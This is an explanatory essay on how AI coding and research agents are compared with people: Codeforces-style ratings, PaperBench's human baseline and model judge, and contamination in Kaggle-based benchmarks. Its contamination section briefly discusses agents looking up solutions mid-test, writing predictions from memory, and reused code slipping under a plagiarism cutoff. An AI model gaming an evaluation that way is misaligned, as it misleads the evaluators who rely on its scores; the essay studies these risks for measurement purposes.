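Codeforces adapted its ratings from the Elo system used in chess. If competitor A has the rating R_A and competitor B has the rating R_B, the chance that A places above B in a round is

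P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of finishing ahead of the other. A contestant rated 200 points higher has a 76% chance, and one rated 400 points higher has a 91% chance, or odds of 10 to 1. These predictions would stay the same if everyone's rating rose by 500 points, so a rating is meaningful only relative to other people's ratings.

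After each round, Codeforces calculates the skill level implied by a contestant's rank and moves the contestant's rating towards it. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as half the distance. Under that rule, a newcomer who starts at zero and always performs at a level of 1000 has a rating of 500 after one round, 750 after two and 875 after three. Evaluators skip this gradual climb when they rate a model. They either average its separate ratings from each round or fit one rating to all its results.

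### Ratings from simulated ranks

For their benchmark, Quan and colleagues used 54 rounds from May to November 2024, with 387 problems in all. A bot submitted each model's programs to the Codeforces website, which ran them on its hidden tests. The researchers then calculated the model's score in each round, inserted it into the human ranking, and solved this equation for the model's rating r:

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i) / 400))

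Here m is the model's rank, r_i is the rating of human contestant i, and the sum runs over all the human contestants. Each term is the probability that contestant i beats the model, so the sum is the expected number of people who finish ahead of it. The sum falls as r rises, so a computer can find r by binary search.

Suppose a model comes 100th in a round with 1,000 human contestants, all rated 1500. Each of them must have had a one-in-ten chance of beating it. The odds are 9 to 1 in the model's favour, so its rating for that round is 1500 + 400 × log₁₀ 9 ≈ 1882.

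*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) also simulated ranks. It used 12 rounds held after the cutoff for o3's training data, each either open to everyone or in Division 1, the hardest of Codeforces's four divisions. For each problem, o3 wrote more than a thousand programs, and a learned scoring function picked up to ten to submit. The problem counted as solved if any of those passed the full set of tests.

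OpenAI then chose the rating that made the observed placings most likely. If P_i is the chance that the model beats contestant i, the log-likelihood for one round is the sum of ln P_i over the contestants it beat, plus the sum of ln(1 − P_i) over the contestants who beat it. The log-likelihood is highest at the rating where the expected number of contestants the model beats equals the number it actually beat.

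For a single round, that is almost the same condition as CodeElo's. CodeElo sets the expected number of people ahead of a model in place m to m, although only m − 1 people are ahead of it. In a large field, this difference of one matters only near the top. For a model far stronger than everyone else, moving from second place to first adds about 120 points under CodeElo's equation (400 × log₁₀ 2). Under maximum likelihood, a model that won every round would have no finite rating.

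### A rating from problem difficulties

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, do without ranks. After a round, Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating, set so that a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. A problem can thus take the place of a human opponent. The chance that a model with rating r solves a problem of difficulty d is

π = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r) / 400))

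Suppose a model solves nine out of ten problems rated 2000. The best-fitting rating makes π equal to 0.9, which again means odds of 9 to 1:

r = 2000 + 400 × log₁₀(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2382

Ten problems leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard error of this estimate is

SE = (400 / ln 10) / √(Σ π(1 − π)) ≈ 174 / √0.9 ≈ 183

so a 95% range runs from about 2020 to 2740. If the model had solved 90 out of 100 such problems, the estimate would be the same and the standard error would fall to 58.

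A model that solved all ten problems would have an infinite rating. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior, which assumes before any results that the model's rating follows a bell curve. The prior pulls the estimate towards the centre of that curve, most strongly when there are few results. For example, a prior centred on 1500 with a standard deviation of 500 would lower the estimate of 2382 to about 2294, and give a model that solved all ten a rating of about 2459.

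Unlike a plain success rate, this method accounts for how difficult the problems are. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that call for "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list, and 37% of those that call for a segment tree, a data structure for questions about ranges of values. The segment-tree problems were harder, with an average difficulty of 2629 compared with 1777 for the two-pointers problems. The model's rating was 2495 on the segment-tree problems and 1923 on the two-pointers problems, so it was stronger on the segment-tree problems even though it solved a smaller share of them.

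### Speed, tries and tests

The three methods also follow different rules:

| | OpenAI's simulation | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 12 rounds, Division 1 or open to all | 54 rounds, none from Division 1 alone | problems from all divisions |
| Tries per problem | up to 10 | up to 8 | 1 in the main results |
| Time taken | median score of comparable human solvers | no time penalty | not scored |
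| Failed tries | lower the score | lower the score | count as unsolved |

Human contestants earn fewer points for a problem the longer they take to solve it. Quan and colleagues assume that a model submits within the first minute and so loses no points for time. OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who solved the same problem after the same number of failed tries. Scoring o3 on its real thinking time would have given it a higher rating if enough processors had worked in parallel, so OpenAI's choice was the more cautious one.

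Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimate that assuming unlimited typing speed adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating. Their own method is only partly neutral on speed, though they describe it as neutral. The difficulty ratings come from timed contests, where some people failed a problem because they ran out of time, so a model with no time limit can still gain an advantage.

A model's rating can depend on the order in which its programs are submitted. If an evaluator generates eight programs and one is correct, submitting that one first adds no penalty, while submitting it last adds seven failed tries. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the best and worst orders for five models in eight rounds. The largest difference was 394 points, for one model in one round, but the typical difference was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average was 17 points with three tries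 per problem and 70 with nine.

Evaluators can remove this problem by averaging over every order. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a short formula for the expected number of failures before the first success, when k out of N programs are correct:

(N − k) / (k + 1)

The k correct programs divide the sequence into k + 1 stretches, and each failure is equally likely to fall in any of them. With one correct program out of eight, the formula gives 3.5 failures. At 50 points each, the model loses 175 points on that problem.

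The quality of the tests also matters, because weak tests accept wrong or slow programs. CodeElo avoids this by using the Codeforces judge, which can also handle problems with more than one right answer. Quan and colleagues found that 30 of the 100 problems they checked were of this kind. OpenAI ran the tests on its own machines and checked its solutions to the hardest problems by submitting them to Codeforces. Zheng, Dong and colleagues had a language model write most of their tests, and they acknowledge that some wrong programs may have passed.

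### The choice of rounds

Quan and colleagues left out Division 1 rounds because most 2024 models couldn't solve the easiest problems in them. OpenAI's o1-mini had an overall rating of 1578 on the remaining rounds. Its average was 1906 in Division 3, where only people rated up to 1600 compete for rating points, and 1197 in rounds open to everyone. A benchmark with more Division 3 rounds would have given the same model a higher rating.

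Easier rounds don't always raise a model's rating. Zheng, Dong and colleagues rated DeepSeek v3.1 at 2070 in Division 2 but only 948 in Division 4, the easiest. They used two rounds from each division and placed all failed attempts before any correct one. In an easy round, many people solve every problem and their ranking depends on time and failed attempts, so this ordering may have lowered the model's rank by many places.

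A model's rating can also depend on when the rounds were held. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 over a series of rounds in 2025, and that two other models also declined. They suggest that problem setters may have begun to target AI models' weaknesses to deter cheating, and mention an ordinary change in contest style as another possible cause. Contamination could produce the same pattern if the models had seen solutions to the older problems, although the researchers tried to prevent this by collecting problems as soon as they appeared.

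A single round gives a very imprecise estimate of a model's rating. For most models in CodeElo, ratings from separate rounds had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. One of the Nemotron-Cascade models performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems. Averaging over 54 rounds reduces the standard error to about 50 points, so a 50-point difference between two models could still easily be chance.

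### One number for uneven skills

The rating formula assumes that a stronger competitor is more likely to solve any given problem, and that each problem is about equally hard for everyone with the same rating. The second assumption often fails for models. In OpenAI's problem-by-problem results for o3, 690 of its 1,162 programs were correct on a problem rated 2900, but only one was correct on a problem rated 2000, which o3 failed to solve with its ten submissions. Under the formula, a person with o3's rating of 2724 would have about a 27% chance of solving the problem rated 2900 and only about a 1.5% chance of failing the one rated 2000.

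LiveCodeBench Pro reports that o4-mini-high had a rating of about 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge. This was almost 1,000 points below its rating on segment-tree problems. People were more consistent across topics. A model's overall rating therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems. When rating o3, OpenAI left out one round because it contained an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade. If o3 was also weak on interactive problems, leaving out the round would have raised its rating a little.

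A rating averages over strengths and weaknesses for both people and models, but it predicts a person's performance on a new set of problems better than a model's.

### How far ratings of the same model differ

DeepSeek reported a rating of 2029 for its model R1 when it first released the model. A later DeepSeek report gave 1530 for what Zheng, Dong and colleagues describe as the same version, and LiveCodeBench Pro put R1 at 1442. Between two contestants, the 499-point difference between DeepSeek's figures would mean odds of about 18 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated one.

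The gap for o4-mini is larger. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719, while Zheng, Cheng and colleagues measured 2116 for o4-mini-high, the same model set to reason for longer. OpenAI allowed several tries per problem and let the model run code, whereas the researchers gave it one try and no tools. When they raised the number of tries from one to ten at the model's medium setting, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334.

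They attribute most of the remaining gap of nearly 400 points to tools. That is plausible, since a model with tools can test its program on small cases and fix mistakes before submitting. But they didn't run the same setup with tools. The thinking setting, the choice of problems and the treatment of speed may also explain part of the gap.

A model's rating can change between runs even when the evaluator keeps the method fixed. Zheng, Dong and colleagues ran the same models three times on the same eight rounds. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third. DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in a Division 1 round on one run and none on another, which changed its rating for that round by 1348 points. Eight rounds is a small sample, and ratings from a longer benchmark would vary less, but readers can't see this variation in a rating from a single run.

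### Percentiles and their reference group

Developers often translate a rating into a percentile, and the result depends on which people they count. Quan and colleagues counted all users with public ratings in November 2024, and a rating of 1603 put a contestant at the 90th percentile. OpenAI compared o3 with the Codeforces leaderboard of active participants. These are OpenAI's percentiles for four of its systems, next to the percentiles that the same ratings have in CodeElo's table:

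| System | Rating | OpenAI's percentile | CodeElo's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | 31st |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 63rd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 92nd |
| o1-ioi, tuned for contests | 2214 | 98th | 99th |

The two lists give fairly similar percentiles except at the bottom, where GPT-4o's differs by 20 points. A list of all users includes people who tried one or two rounds and left, and under the updating rule that Quan and colleagues describe, those people have low ratings whatever their skill. Leaving them out lowers a low-rated model's percentile.

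That can't be the whole explanation. Removing enough low-rated users to bring 808 down to the 11th percentile would also bring 1258 down to about the 52nd, but OpenAI puts it at the 62nd. The active list probably also leaves out many stronger users who have stopped competing, or the two counts may come from different times.

Near the top of the ratings, a rank is more informative than a percentile. OpenAI placed o3 at the 99.8th percentile and among the 200 best active participants. It also noted that the very best human participants were still much stronger, solving more than 85% of the problems in the rounds they entered.

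### Ratings in 2026

o3's 2724 was remarkable in February 2025, but newer models have passed it by a wide margin. The highest recent figure comes from DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, the company reports 3471 for that model and 3348 for its older V4-Pro.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek tested its model on 14 Division 1 rounds from May to November 2025, with 114 problems and tests written by experts. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and the evaluators drew ten at random and submitted them in random order. They took the score for a solved problem from human solvers, as OpenAI did. They then converted each simulated rank into a rating and averaged over all possible draws to remove the effect of a lucky order.

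With this method, V4-Pro had a rating of 3206, GPT-5.4 had 3168 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 3052. DeepSeek calls V4-Pro comparable to GPT-5.4, which is fair. The gap between them is 38 points, and an average over 14 rounds has a standard error of roughly 80 to 130 points if ratings vary from round to round as much as they did in CodeElo. Running V4-Pro at a lower thinking setting made a larger difference, reducing its rating to 2919.

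V4-Pro's rating rose from 3206 to 3348 between the two papers, but its scores on other benchmarks rose too, so the increase doesn't measure how much the method matters. DeepSeek may have updated the model, the benchmark or both.

Some laboratories still publish ratings. In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reported separate ratings for the model with and without Python. Academic researchers also still use methods from 2025. *Solvita* (2026) uses CodeElo's method and states that its figure is not an official account rating. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) uses the method from LiveCodeBench Pro.

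But ratings no longer cover all the leading models. DeepSeek's September comparison has no Codeforces rating for Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Developers can also cite direct results against people. An OpenAI system beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026), and an NVIDIA system outscored the top human at this year's informatics olympiad (Ginsburg, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026).

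Ratings at this level are also harder to estimate precisely. DeepSeek placed V4-Pro 23rd among human contestants when its rating was 3206, so very few people have ratings near 3471. An estimate that high depends on how the model places against a handful of contestants, in rounds where solving one more problem might move it from third place to first.

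## How PaperBench compares models with recruited PhDs

PaperBench collected a new human baseline from eight people with doctoral training in machine learning. The evaluators could choose the participants and set the conditions, but they have very few human results to compare a model with. A Codeforces rating, by contrast, draws on the results of thousands of contestants.

### The task

An agent has to reproduce a paper's main results without the authors' code. Experiments that appear only in an appendix don't count. The agent may browse the web, but a run that uses a forbidden website scores zero. Starace and colleagues hide the marking scheme, so the agent has to judge from the paper which results matter most.

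Every submission needs a script that the evaluators can run on a clean machine to repeat the whole replication. They allow each script up to 12 hours on one GPU. The agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few agents got as far as running full experiments.

The benchmark uses well-regarded papers, but they cover a limited range of research. Starace and colleagues left out theory papers and any paper that needed several linked machines, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They then approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help write the marking schemes.

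### How the rubric produces a score

The marking scheme, or rubric, is a tree. At the top is the replication of the whole paper, below it are the paper's main contributions, and at the ends of the branches are the "leaves", single requirements that a submission either passes or fails. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Each item higher up gets the weighted average of the items directly below it:

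score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of item i and wᵢ is its weight, which reflects its importance and not its difficulty. A made-up rubric with six leaves shows how this works:

| Part of the paper | Weight of part | Requirement | Weight within part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 3 | Model code is correct | 1 | pass |
| Method | 3 | Training code is correct | 1 | fail |
| Main experiment | 5 | Experiment code is correct | 2 | pass |
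| Main experiment | 5 | Experiment runs | 1 | pass |
| Main experiment | 5 | Result matches the paper | 2 | fail |
| Second experiment | 2 | Experiment code is correct | 1 | fail |

The method scores 1/2 = 0.5, the main experiment (2 + 1)/5 = 0.6, and the second experiment 0. The replication score is (3 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.45, or 45%, even though the submission reproduces no results.

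The real rubrics use the same three kinds of requirement. Of the 8,316 leaves, 3,674 are about whether the code looks correct, 4,076 about whether some step ran, and only 566 about whether a result matches the paper. Each paper has between 69 and 1,963 leaves, but the headline score averages over papers, so all papers count equally however long their rubrics are.

Starace and colleagues included the code and execution requirements to give partial credit, and agents in 2025 earned little else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main experiment, scored 35.4% on code, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on results. Its overall score was 21.0%, almost all of it from code that looked right, so the code requirements seem to carry more than half the weight.

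### The model that does the marking

Marking one submission by hand can take an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, instead. It marks one leaf of the rubric at a time, using the paper, the full rubric and the relevant files. If the submission is too long, it first selects the ten most relevant files. Marking a submission this way cost about $66, compared with $1,200 for a human expert, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

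To test this judge, the researchers marked partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the results. They report an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the judge's passes that the human marker also passed) and recall R (the share of the human marker's passes that the judge found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Complete agreement would score 1. As the judge, o3-mini scored 0.83, while random marking scored 0.49. Using o1 instead raised the score only to 0.84 and cost more than ten times as much.

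The judge's F1 was 0.94 on results requirements, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code, so it was least reliable on code, which supplies most of the marks. Random mistakes should largely cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but a tendency to accept plausible code that doesn't work would not, and it could favor an agent that writes a lot of code quickly.

The test of the judge is also small, with only five papers. Its replications were either new or adapted from the original authors' code, so the judge may be more or less accurate on work by an agent or a recruited PhD.

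### Eight participants and twelve attempts

The participants came from universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. OpenAI screened their CVs and then tested them on machine learning and Git, a tool for managing code. The eight people made three attempts at each of four papers, twelve in total, so some must have worked on more than one paper.

Starace and colleagues assigned participants to the papers those participants felt most confident about replicating, which probably raised the human scores. But there were only four papers, so a participant could feel most confident about one without having worked on its topic for years.

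Participants worked part-time over four weeks. After the first week, the researchers marked all three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue. They measured time from timesheets, and experiments that ran unattended overnight counted towards the total. A participant with 48 recorded hours may therefore have spent far fewer actively working.

Each participant had one Nvidia A10 graphics processor, the same kind the agents used, except in four attempts where no A10 was available and the participant got a faster A100. The researchers expect this made little difference, because they reran every submission on an A10.

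The participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the baseline measures people working with the AI tools of the time, perhaps including o1 itself. People would probably have scored lower without such tools and would probably score much higher with today's.

Starace and colleagues don't report what they paid the participants, whether higher scores earned more, or whether anyone dropped out. The human attempt at one of the four papers, on adapting a trained model to new kinds of data, ended at 24 hours, and they give no reason. They left that paper out of the 48-hour comparison, so the best-known human score, 41.4%, covers three papers.

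### People and o1 over time

For the comparison, o1 worked for up to 36 hours in a scaffold that didn't let it stop early. The researchers graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours and averaged three runs per paper.

o1 was ahead at first. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then improved very little. The participants made slow progress in the early hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and pulled ahead after 24 hours. Wijk et al. (2025) found in *RE-Bench* that people also gained more than agents from extra time on other research tasks. Across all 20 papers, extending o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 raised its average only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

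On the three papers with a 48-hour human result, o1 scored 26.6% and the best human attempts scored 41.4%. By weighted requirements, those human attempts scored 72.4% on code, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on matching the papers' results. An agent that reached 41.4% would equal what these people achieved in 48 hours, but it might still be far from replicating a paper.

OpenAI also offers a cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on this version, which should be compared with the human score of 72.4% for code, though that score covers only three papers. Comparing it with the overall human score of 41.4% would make o1 look slightly better than the PhDs.

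### How much of the gap is real

The participants scored 14.8 percentage points higher than o1, partly because Starace and colleagues compared the best of three human attempts with the average of three o1 runs.

o1's individual results give an idea of how much this matters. In its 12-hour runs on all 20 papers, the average score was 24.4%. Taking the best of the three runs on each paper instead gives 29.8%, which is 5.4 points higher. If the same were true of the 36-hour runs on the three papers, o1 would score about 32%, and the human lead would shrink to roughly nine points.

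This correction is only approximate. The researchers chose the best human attempt after a week, not at the end, so they may have stopped someone who started slowly but would have finished above 41.4%. But recruited people may differ from one another more than runs of the same model do, in which case taking the best of three raised the human score by more than 5.4 points.

The small number of papers is a bigger problem. Each human score at 48 hours comes from one person's work on one paper, so if a single participant had scored 15 points lower, the average would have dropped by five. People and o1 worked on the same papers, which removes some of the effect of an easy or hard selection. It is fairly credible that PhDs with AI assistants could outperform o1 on these papers, given two days, but there is too little data to estimate by how much.

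### Results since April 2025

After Starace and colleagues released PaperBench in April 2025, OpenAI used a shortened version in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. This version has ten papers, each needing less than 10 GB of outside data, and the model can't browse the web.

In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the highest score of any of its models on those ten papers. In December, it put GPT-5.2 one point lower, and it then reported a new high for GPT-5.2-Codex. These scores can't be compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0%, because the papers and the rules differ. OpenAI also gives no human comparison for them. In the GPT-5.2 system card, it compares the model with PhD-level experts on biology tests, but when discussing PaperBench it mentions only other OpenAI models.

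OpenAI then left PaperBench out of its tests of AI self-improvement for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and for GPT-5.5 in April, when it added a test on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. By July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the tests also included improving the training of a small language model. OpenAI said it wanted more realistic, end-to-end tasks. It explained what was wrong with two of the older tests, but PaperBench wasn't one of them.

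Researchers elsewhere still run the full benchmark. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, used it to test AiScientist, a system in which one agent hands work to others that specialize in reading the paper, planning, coding or running experiments. The agents record their findings in shared files, so that a later agent can pick up where an earlier one stopped. The researchers also ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 as a reference for what a leading commercial system could do. These are the main averages over all 20 papers:

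| Scaffold and model | Year | Time limit | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 12 hours | o3-mini | 21.0% |
| IterativeAgent, o1 | 2025 | 12 hours | o3-mini | 24.4% |
| IterativeAgent, o1 | 2025 | 36 hours | o3-mini | 26.0% |
| BasicAgent, GLM-5 | 2026 | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | 22.6% |
| IterativeAgent, GLM-5 | 2026 | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | 22.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | 29.5% |
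| AiScientist, Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | 30.5% |
| AiScientist, GLM-5 | 2026 | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | 33.7% |

(BasicAgent lets a model stop when it likes, and IterativeAgent keeps it working until time runs out.)

AiScientist's 33.7% is well above the scores of 2025. AiScientist with GLM-5 cost $12.20 per paper, compared with about $400 for a 12-hour run of o1.

The rest of the table shows suspiciously little progress. With IterativeAgent, the much newer GLM-5 scored two points less than o1 had a year earlier, despite having twice as long. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored lower than o1's 12-hour average on eight of the 20 papers. Codex took far fewer steps than the other agents, so it may have stopped too soon, but that wouldn't explain GLM-5's result.

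The most likely explanation is a stricter judge. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark the submissions, and it may reject code that o3-mini would have passed. If so, the 2026 scores understate the progress, and the human score of 41.4% would also fall if GPT-5.4 marked the humans' submissions.

### Twenty papers against three

AiScientist scores 33.7%, about eight points below the PhDs' 41%, but this gap is not a reliable measure of its distance from human level because the agents' scores are averages over 20 papers and the PhDs' score is an average over three. Chen and colleagues' introduction similarly puts the 21% scored by the best agent in 2025 beside the PhDs' 41%.

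AiScientist's score depends heavily on which papers are chosen. With GLM-5, it scored 61.1% on its best paper and 8.3% on its worst, and averaged 56.4% on its three best and 11.1% on its three worst. The human comparison used three of 19 papers, excluding the one on which work ended at 24 hours. AiScientist would average more than the human score of 41.4% on 160 of the 969 possible sets of three, or about one in six. Its overall average therefore doesn't show whether it would beat the human score on the three papers used in the comparison.

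o1 does provide one reason to think that the three papers were fairly typical. Its 36-hour score was 26.6% on them and 26.0% on all 20. But a set of papers that is typical for o1 may be easy or hard for another system. On a paper about training neural networks to solve physics equations, o1 averaged 16.8% in its 12-hour runs, while AiScientist with GLM-5 scored 58.8%. Nor does o1's result show how the participants would have done on the other 17 papers.

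The comparison could be updated fairly without new participants. Someone with access to the human submissions could have a current judge mark them again, run current agents several times on the same three papers, and report both the average and the best of three. Chen and colleagues put the cost of marking all 20 papers with GPT-5.4 at about $832, so marking three human submissions would cost roughly $125. The result would still cover only three papers, and the human participants would still be people who had only the AI assistants of early 2025 or before.

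## What models may have learned from published solutions

When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on PaperBench in 2026, the 20 papers were about two years old, and the original code for nearly all of them was online. The model could have been trained on that code, whereas the recruited PhDs had to work without it. The problem is much larger for past Kaggle and Codeforces contests, because so many people publish their solutions after a contest ends.

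### Where a model could meet the answers

The original contestants could also use some of the material that a model may have read about their contest:

| Material | What it gives away | Could contestants use it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Contest description | the task, the data and the metric | yes |
| Public notebooks | working code | only those posted before the deadline |
| Winners' write-ups | the methods that won | no |
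| Codeforces editorials | the intended algorithm | no |
| Test labels | the answers | no |
| Web pages found during the run | any of the above | they could search, but the solutions weren't there yet |

Kaggle contestants share a lot of code and advice while a contest is still open. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report a median of 1,400 forum messages per featured contest in a recent year. A later model's training data may include those messages and everything people posted after the deadline. Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AgentGA*, warn that such training data could include discussions of data leaks, recipes for preparing the data and complete programs. A model might then start with information about a flaw in the data that took contestants weeks to find.

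Test labels are a particular risk in MLE-bench because the answers to most of its rebuilt tests have been public since each contest opened. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave the GPT-4 base model the first few rows of Kaggle's Titanic dataset, and it reproduced several more. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they have tested has memorized the contents of standard Kaggle test datasets in detail.

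MLE-bench requires agents to train a separate model and submit its predictions, rather than write predictions from their own knowledge. To enforce this rule, Chan and colleagues used a language model to check the logs of all medal-winning attempts. It flagged 14.1% of those by o1-preview for containing predictions the agent had written itself, but human reviewers judged all of these to be false alarms.

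An agent with internet access can also look up a solution during the test. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls this search-time contamination and notes that it inflates scores even on benchmarks that were uncontaminated when built. MLE-bench forbids agents from viewing solutions online and asks developers to state whether their agent had internet access.

Some agents, such as KompeteAI, are designed to search for ideas in research papers and in winning solutions to similar Kaggle contests. Kulibaba and colleagues blocked KompeteAI from seeing solutions to the contest it was attempting. This kind of retrieval is fair, because a human contestant could also have studied earlier contests. Without retrieval, the share of human entrants the agent beat fell by only about two and a half percentage points, so retrieval doesn't seem to account for much of its performance.

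### The three checks in MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues looked for contamination in three ways and found no sign that it had systematically raised scores.

They first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually by winners explaining their approach. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text the model has trained on. Familiarity with a document of T tokens is the average probability:

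F = (1/T) Σ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

They found no correlation between this and GPT-4o's score in the same contest, measured on a scale from the example submission's score to the gold threshold.

This measure can easily miss contamination. A model assigns high probabilities to formulaic text even if it has never seen it. If GPT-4o had trained on the pages of all 75 contests, the differences in familiarity would mostly reflect how predictable the writing was, and there might be no correlation. Well-known contests may also be harder, which would hide any benefit from knowing them. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes related methods for detecting memorised test data as noisy and contested.

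The researchers also rewrote all 75 contest descriptions, removing the contest's name, every mention of Kaggle and any unnecessary text. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5 ± 0.6% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4 ± 1.0% with the rewritten ones, so it probably didn't rely heavily on recognising a contest by its name or wording.

A smaller effect remains possible. If the margins are standard errors, as in the main results, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.2 points, so the result is compatible with a true fall of two points, or nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. An agent could also recognise a contest from its data. It may not need to recognise the contest if it has learned from the winners' posts which methods work on photographs of diseased eyes.

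Chan and colleagues used Dolos, a plagiarism detector, to look for copied code. Dolos ignores the names of variables and functions, breaks each program into overlapping sequences of 23 tokens, and calculates the fraction of sequences that two programs share. The researchers compared agents' submissions with the top 50 notebooks from the same contest. A similarity above 60% leads to disqualification and a manual review. None of the medal-winning submissions from GPT-4o or o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold exceeded that threshold.

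A 60% similarity cutoff catches wholesale copying but little else. An agent that copied 40 crucial lines into a 400-line program would share only about 10% of its code with the source. It could also avoid detection by copying from a notebook outside the top 50.

Brilliantov and colleagues improved on this check when they tested their own agent on 30 of the contests. They compared its code with 1,350 real solutions, using the similarity between independently written human solutions as a baseline. The agent's code overlapped with human solutions about as much as independent work would. This comparison is better evidence than a fixed cutoff because it accounts for the code people share when they use the same standard tools.

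But comparing code can't detect a reused strategy. Suppose a winner's post explains that three particular models work well together and that many of the training labels are wrong. An agent could follow that advice in entirely new code, and Dolos wouldn't flag it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily detect this kind of reuse.

### What a remembered strategy is worth

Programming contests give some idea of how much knowing a strategy helps. After a contest, the organisers or other experts often publish an editorial explaining how to solve each problem. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) tested 19 models on 83 problems with and without these editorials. With them, the models solved considerably more problems on the first try, and their simulated rank among human contestants also rose considerably. They still failed on many problems, mostly because their programs gave wrong answers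 or ran too slowly.

A model that has trained on an editorial may remember it only partly, so the benefit of contamination is probably smaller. But the experiment shows that knowing the right idea can help a model a lot, even when it has to write all the code itself.

Brilliantov and colleagues also argue that if their agent had memorised solutions, a single response from the model should score nearly as well as a full run in which the agent tests and corrects its work. A gap between the two is evidence against word-for-word recall, but not against a remembered strategy, because a model that knows the right approach may still need many attempts to get the code working.

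The null results for GPT-4o are weak evidence about later models. With AIDE, GPT-4o won medals in fewer than 10% of its attempts and failed to submit a valid file in about 45%. A model that programs better can make better use of the same remembered idea. Later models may also have trained on more material about these contests, including the benchmark itself. Chan and colleagues explicitly make no guarantees about future models.

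A 2024 study could not test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as planned because the service repeatedly blocked the model's outputs as "recitation", which suggests that they closely matched existing text or code. The filter may have reacted to standard code that appears in thousands of programs, but the missing model is still an awkward gap in a study that found no sign of inflated scores.

### Contests newer than the model

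A more direct way to avoid contamination is to use contests that began after the model's training cutoff. Few MLE-bench contests qualify for any current model. *AutoMind* (2025) notes that most MLE-bench contests date from before 2023, and several from 2018 or earlier. For this reason, it adds two recent contests to its evaluation.

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tests ten models on four Kaggle contests on tabular data, all of which opened after the models' stated cutoffs. The earliest contest opened in late October 2025, and the cutoffs are June 2025 or earlier. The agents had no internet access. Each model had 4, 10 or 20 minutes per attempt, and Pinchuk reports the median of five successful runs.

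These precautions rule out most contamination, but the cutoffs apply only to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers train their models further afterwards. Five of the ten models, including the best performer, MiniMax-M2.1, came out in December 2025, so their later training could have included newer material.

TML-bench can't show how much contamination raises scores elsewhere, because it has no older contests for comparison. Nor does it compare the models with people. For each contest and time limit, Pinchuk gives the best model a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0:

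score = (v − v_worst) / (v_best − v_worst)

Here v is the model's median result. If every model did equally badly on unseen contests, these scores would stay the same.

Kulibaba and colleagues did compare old and new contests, with people as the reference. In addition to the 15 MLE-bench contests described earlier, their Kompete-bench has 11 contests from 2024 and 2025, and Kaggle scored the agents' entries in both groups. No agent won a medal in any of the newer contests. The share of human entrants that each agent beat was also far lower:

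| Agent | 15 older contests | 11 newer contests |
|---|---|---|
| KompeteAI | 47.6% | 14.0% |
| ML-Master | 41.2% | 10.4% |
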